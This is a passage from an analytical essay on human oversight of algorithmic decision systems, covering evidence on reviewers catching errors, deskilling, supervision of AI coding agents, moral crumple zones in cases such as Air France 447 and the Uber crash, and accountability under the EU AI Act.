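Some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016 the county introduced a tool that scored the risk of calls to its child welfare hotline from 1 to 20, but faulty database queries sometimes made it display the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions through 2017.

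The tool labelled some high-risk calls as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. They investigated 66 per cent of the calls with this label, but only 57 per cent of those that had received it by mistake. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to 15 per cent of the rest, which suggests that the staff had chosen well.

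The staff could not have detected the errors from the score alone. They also had the call, county records that still held the correct information, and time to check them. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study therefore limits Green's extension of Bainbridge but does not refute it. The staff compensated for scores calculated from bad inputs, which they could check. Bainbridge's question is closer to whether they could improve on a correctly calculated score.

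### Loss of skill

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well as those hired before. There is some evidence from medicine on how using AI affects people's skills. During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible growths on the screen, and researchers can compare how well doctors find growths unaided before and after they get used to the AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the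 patients or the season could also explain the fall.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Without AI, the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7 per cent of procedures before the AI phase and 30.0 per cent after it. The estimates are imprecise, and for experienced doctors they are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise, so a modest loss of skill remains possible. The doctors in both studies had learned to work without AI, so neither study tests Bainbridge's worry about a generation that never acquires the skill.

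### People who supervise AI agents

Programmers can now hand a whole task to an AI agent and review the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote defective code. Participants readily noticed defects that made the automatic checks fail. When defective code passed the checks, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks, although they had been warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants seldom suspected these errors of omission. They rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five in 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed the defect.

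Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of these silent defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes against 5.8), so an employer who wants effective review will probably have to give up some of the time the agent saves.

Better displays may not be enough to help reviewers catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, though the sample was too small to rule out a small benefit. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the research behind the design, people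 who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people receive so many requests for permission that they stop reading them. They want employers to rotate overseers and preserve their skills. Approval fatigue is plausible, but the colonoscopy results are a reason for caution about how quickly experts lose their skills.

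### Remedies for over-reliance

The EDPS suggests that overseers record their own judgement before they see the system's output. Green cites experiments from 2019 and 2021 that support this suggestion. Green calls the method promising but doubts that training or design can fully solve the problem.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice does not guarantee an independent decision. A reviewer can still abandon a correct judgement when she sees wrong advice, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes measuring automation bias by counting such reversals. Her first judgement may also be influenced by advice she saw in earlier cases. After working with biased AI advice, Kuhl and Bush's participants made unaided choices that leaned the same way, or the opposite way if the AI had explained its recommendations. A recruiter who has used the ranking software for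 a year might have picked up some of its biases.

Employers can also make the system easier to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data, and were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort. Requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides, as Allegheny County did for some calls, therefore probably leaves more errors uncorrected. It may also deter bad overrides, which by the break-even rule could matter more if the system is very accurate.

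Feedback may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent to 51 per cent, though practice might explain part of the rise. Seeing the agent fail had a shorter-lived effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed a single task correctly in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, planted errors of the kind the EDPS recommends would have to be very frequent to keep overseers alert. Bainbridge expected frequent failures to destroy overseers' trust in the machine.

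## Whether a human reviewer makes anyone accountable

One reason to put a person in charge of an AI system is to catch errors. Another is to make somebody answer for its decisions, which means explaining them, hearing objections and correcting mistakes. That person is also easy to blame when something goes wrong.

A reviewer can do one of these things without the others. The retailer's recruiter might correct many errors in the ranking without speaking to an applicant, or explain rejections she had no power to prevent. She might also lose her job because the ranking discriminated against women, although she could not have detected the discrimination from any single application.

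Blaming someone for a wrong decision is fair only if they knew it was wrong or could have found out. They must also have had enough time to act, the authority to change the decision, and real influence on the outcome. Nominal review usually doesn't meet these conditions. If the recruiter has only seconds for each application and her manager discourages overrides, she lacks the time to find a mistake and, in practice, the authority to correct it. But if she has a week and a clear mandate, and still approves the top ten names unread, she deserves some of the blame because she chose to make her review nominal.

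It therefore matters who made the review nominal. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in these arrangements are often outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid pointless scapegoating by assigning responsibility according to how each arrangement works.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", a person wrongly held responsible for an action despite having had limited control over the behaviour of an automated or autonomous system. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash and absorbs force that would otherwise reach the driver. The operator similarly takes blame that would otherwise damage the system's reputation.

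Ordinary scapegoating is broader, since a company can unfairly blame an accountant or a caretaker for what others did. In Elish's cases, the blame falls on the operator because of how engineers, managers and regulators have divided control between the person and the machine. This can happen without anyone intending it. Blaming the operator also protects the technology by making it look faultless.

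One of her cases is Three Mile Island. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct reading of the water level. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, but had kept the reactor running. The presidential commission recognised such systemic problems, but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

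### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris flew into ice crystals over the Atlantic. The crystals blocked the Pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without airspeed readings, so it disconnected, and the two pilots in the cockpit had to fly the aircraft themselves. The flight computers also switched to a mode called Alternate Law, in which they no longer overruled commands that risked a stall. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

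One of the pilots pulled back on his control stick, perhaps in panic, and the nose rose. A synthetic voice announced a stall. The standard remedy is to point the nose down, but he pulled back again. His colleague tried to take over. Neither could feel through his own stick what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The captain, who had been out of the cockpit, returned but could not work out what was happening either.

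The angle between the wings and the oncoming air eventually reached 41 degrees, although a stall begins at about 10. The computer treated such an extreme reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

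Elish cites Bainbridge to help explain why the pilots failed: automation had let their skills fade, then returned control to them in an emergency. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where they monitored systems more than they flew. French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew, poor training, and the crew's responses among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the crew.

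Elish also argues that certification had left the pilots as the only part of the system that could be at fault. Under the American guidance she cites, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. The autopilot on Flight 447 disengaged as designed, so by this standard it had not failed. No certificate covered how the autopilot, alarms and crew worked together, and Elish attributes the crash mainly to problems in that interaction.

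This is slightly overstated, because the sensors did fail, and Airbus had already begun replacing that type. Some blame may also have been fair, since the pilots had full authority over the aircraft and stall recovery is basic knowledge for a pilot. But Elish's argument requires only that they received more than their share of the blame.

In May 2026 a French appeal court took a different view from the early headlines and convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. A lower court had acquitted both in 2023. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the judges held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" because they should have dealt sooner with known risks, including sensor icing and inadequate training. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that each received the maximum fine of €225,000 and that both said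 they would appeal. Because the pilots were dead, the court did not have to choose between punishing them and punishing the companies.

### The Uber test car

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel as a safety driver, there to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Uber's software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which would probably have stopped it in time but was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down just before the crash.

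Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver. In 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In 2020, they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. They accused her of being distracted by her phone, which she had denied using, and federal accident investigators named her as the main cause of the crash, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). The investigators also criticised Uber's supervision of its safety drivers. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

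Vasquez had a brake pedal and the authority to use it, so if she was looking at her phone, she deserved some blame. But Uber had given her a long, dull monitoring task, the kind people do badly, and had disabled a safeguard that might have compensated for her lapse. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez's share of the responsibility.

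### When the maker takes the blame

Elish gives Therac-25 as an example of an automated system that did not create a moral crumple zone. It was a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician typed a certain series of commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation while displaying an error that implied it had not. The technician would then repeat the dose. Many lawsuits against the manufacturer followed, and a newspaper headline blamed a "Computer Mistake".

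Moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first, by which time investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Also, the only sign the technicians had of a malfunction was that some patients reported pain.

Hiring software is more like Therac-25 than Flight 447 in these respects. Discrimination usually comes to light slowly, through statistics, and the recruiter couldn't have seen it as it happened. The public would probably blame the software or the retailer before blaming her. A wrongful arrest is more like a plane crash, because it happens on a particular day and involves identifiable officers.

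Elish also says her article is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She expects those perceptions to influence courts and official reports. The Uber case is consistent with that expectation, but the Flight 447 convictions are not.

### Green's second conclusion

Green applies Elish's idea to government. He finds little evidence that people can oversee algorithms well, and he concludes that oversight rules themselves cause harm by making flawed algorithms look safe and by shifting blame from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff.

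The example of false reassurance is State v. Loomis, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court worried about errors and bias in the tool, but it allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing if they also received a list of concerns about COMPAS and did not let the score determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

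Green considers this reasoning circular. A score cannot improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one if it may only support a sentence that the judge would have chosen anyway. The court has a partial defence, since it could uphold one sentence on the ground that the score did not affect it, without ruling that scores must never affect a sentence.

Green's practical objection is more convincing. A judge who reads that a tool may be biased doesn't learn which scores are wrong, and people often shift their decisions towards a score without noticing. If the court didn't trust COMPAS without a judge, it needed evidence that judges correct the tool's mistakes, and Green finds very little such evidence.

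Green's example of shifting blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the way police had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet Green reports that, by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Police used it almost exclusively on Black suspects, although researchers had shown that facial recognition was less accurate on Black faces.

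The chief was partly right, because a tool that is usually wrong can still supply leads if detectives check every one. Green accepts that the investigation could have been more thorough. But a police force that adopts such a tool depends heavily on those checks, which is risky because officers may trust too many false matches, as they did in London. The leaders who chose the system should have to answer for that choice.

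Agencies can also change how they describe an algorithm to suit the situation. Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise. When the public raised concerns, the service described the algorithm as a "second opinion" that staff would review.

### Institutional oversight

Green instead proposes institutional oversight of high-stakes government algorithms. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a written justification and win approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, already follows a similar procedure for surveillance technology, discussing each proposal at a public meeting before approving or rejecting it.

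The agency must first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police, however accurate the system is. For other uses, the agency considers how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs, meaning judgement about individual circumstances and conflicting goals. A trustworthy algorithm is open to inspection and has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, with stricter tests required when the stakes are higher.

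| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Adding up a claimant's income under fixed rules takes little discretion, so an agency could leave it to a well-tested program. Sentencing takes a lot of discretion, so even an accurate risk score would need proof that it improves judges' decisions.

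If the agency plans to have people review the algorithm's outputs, it must show that the review works. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, followed by tests with the staff who would use the algorithm. After adopting the algorithm, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Leaders who skipped these tests could not fairly blame staff for failing at a task that nobody had shown they could do. Green would still hold staff accountable, but less so if their task was unreasonable.

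All this takes money and time, and a small town may be unable to run its own experiments. Delay also does harm if officials make worse decisions without the algorithm. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform its practices in other ways, though those reforms take time too. A public vote may not protect the people most at risk, because a majority can approve a tool that mainly harms a minority. Green acknowledges that robust public participation remains an open challenge. Leaders might also use the vote as an excuse, much as they now use the reviewer.

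Requiring evidence still seems worth the cost when a mistake could put someone in prison. Agencies that use the same tool could share the cost of early tests, although each would need to check how its own staff use the tool. The proposal does not cover private employers such as the retailer.

### A person who can answer

Most of this criticism treats the reviewer as an error detector. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, including justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected, providing accountability and slowing the process down.

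In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) defend oversight partly because it allows for empathy. They describe a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that the student has a learning disability or looks after siblings at home. The teacher can extend a deadline or change the form of assessment. Software that applied the same standard to everyone would penalise the student again.

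The recruiter could do something similar. Suppose a rejected applicant phones to explain that he left his last job to care for his dying father. She can offer him an interview or, if she still refuses, tell him why. As with the applicant on maternity leave, she can do this without predicting job performance better than the software does. The caller also gets someone who has to justify the decision to him.

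This is the best argument for human oversight, but it has limits. Discretion can be cruel as well as merciful, as racial disparities in American judges' pretrial decisions show. The recruiter can explain a rejection honestly only if she knows the reasons for it, and she also needs time to listen. A nominal reviewer provides little more than a name on the rejection letter. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the AI Act for not requiring that overseers have enough time.

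The argument also supports hearing objections after a decision more strongly than having a person approve every output. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that when the law permits a fully automated decision, the GDPR already lets the person affected ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A reviewer can then concentrate on people who have something to tell her. But applicants who don't know the software made a mistake are unlikely to object, so the organisation still needs another way to find errors.

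Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of carelessly adding a person to the machine. For example, if reviewers are there to show mercy, the law should give them time to hear people out, and if they are there to catch errors, it should require tests of how many they catch.

### Whom the AI Act can penalise

The AI Act puts its oversight duties on organisations. The overseer acts for the deployer and has no separate duties under the Act. Article 99 provides for fines on "operators", which includes providers and deployers but not their employees. A deployer that breaches its duties under Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. Once these duties apply in December 2027, a regulator could fine the retailer for failing to train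 the recruiter, but it could not fine the recruiter.

A self-employed professional who uses a high-risk system is both deployer and overseer, so a regulator could fine that person. Each member state also decides how far it will fine its own public bodies, so a police force might escape a penalty that a company would have to pay.

The crumple-zone criticism is therefore mostly wrong about fines under the AI Act. The GDPR also holds the organisation responsible for automated decisions, as Levitina explains. But an employer can still dismiss an overseer, and a national court can apply ordinary criminal law to her, as the Arizona court did with Vasquez.

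The Act could also repeat the problem that Elish found in autopilot certification. If an overseer misses a harmful error, the provider can argue that it enabled her to override the system, and the deployer that it gave her training and authority. She then seems to be the only part of the system that failed. Corrêa and colleagues call overseers "the last and weakest link" and argue that deployers should test oversight tasks before assigning them. Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of Article 14 would also help, because a provider could not defend itself by citing an override that overseers cannot use effectively.

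People harmed by an AI system may want compensation as well as a fine. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make compensation easier to claim, but the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that this exclusion gave companies an incentive to claim that they had a human in the loop. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

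Records may also make an overseer look more responsible than she was. The log of a two-person check, for example, may not show how many other matches the two people had to verify that hour, or whether a manager had told them to hurry. Overseers would be wise to keep their own record of both.
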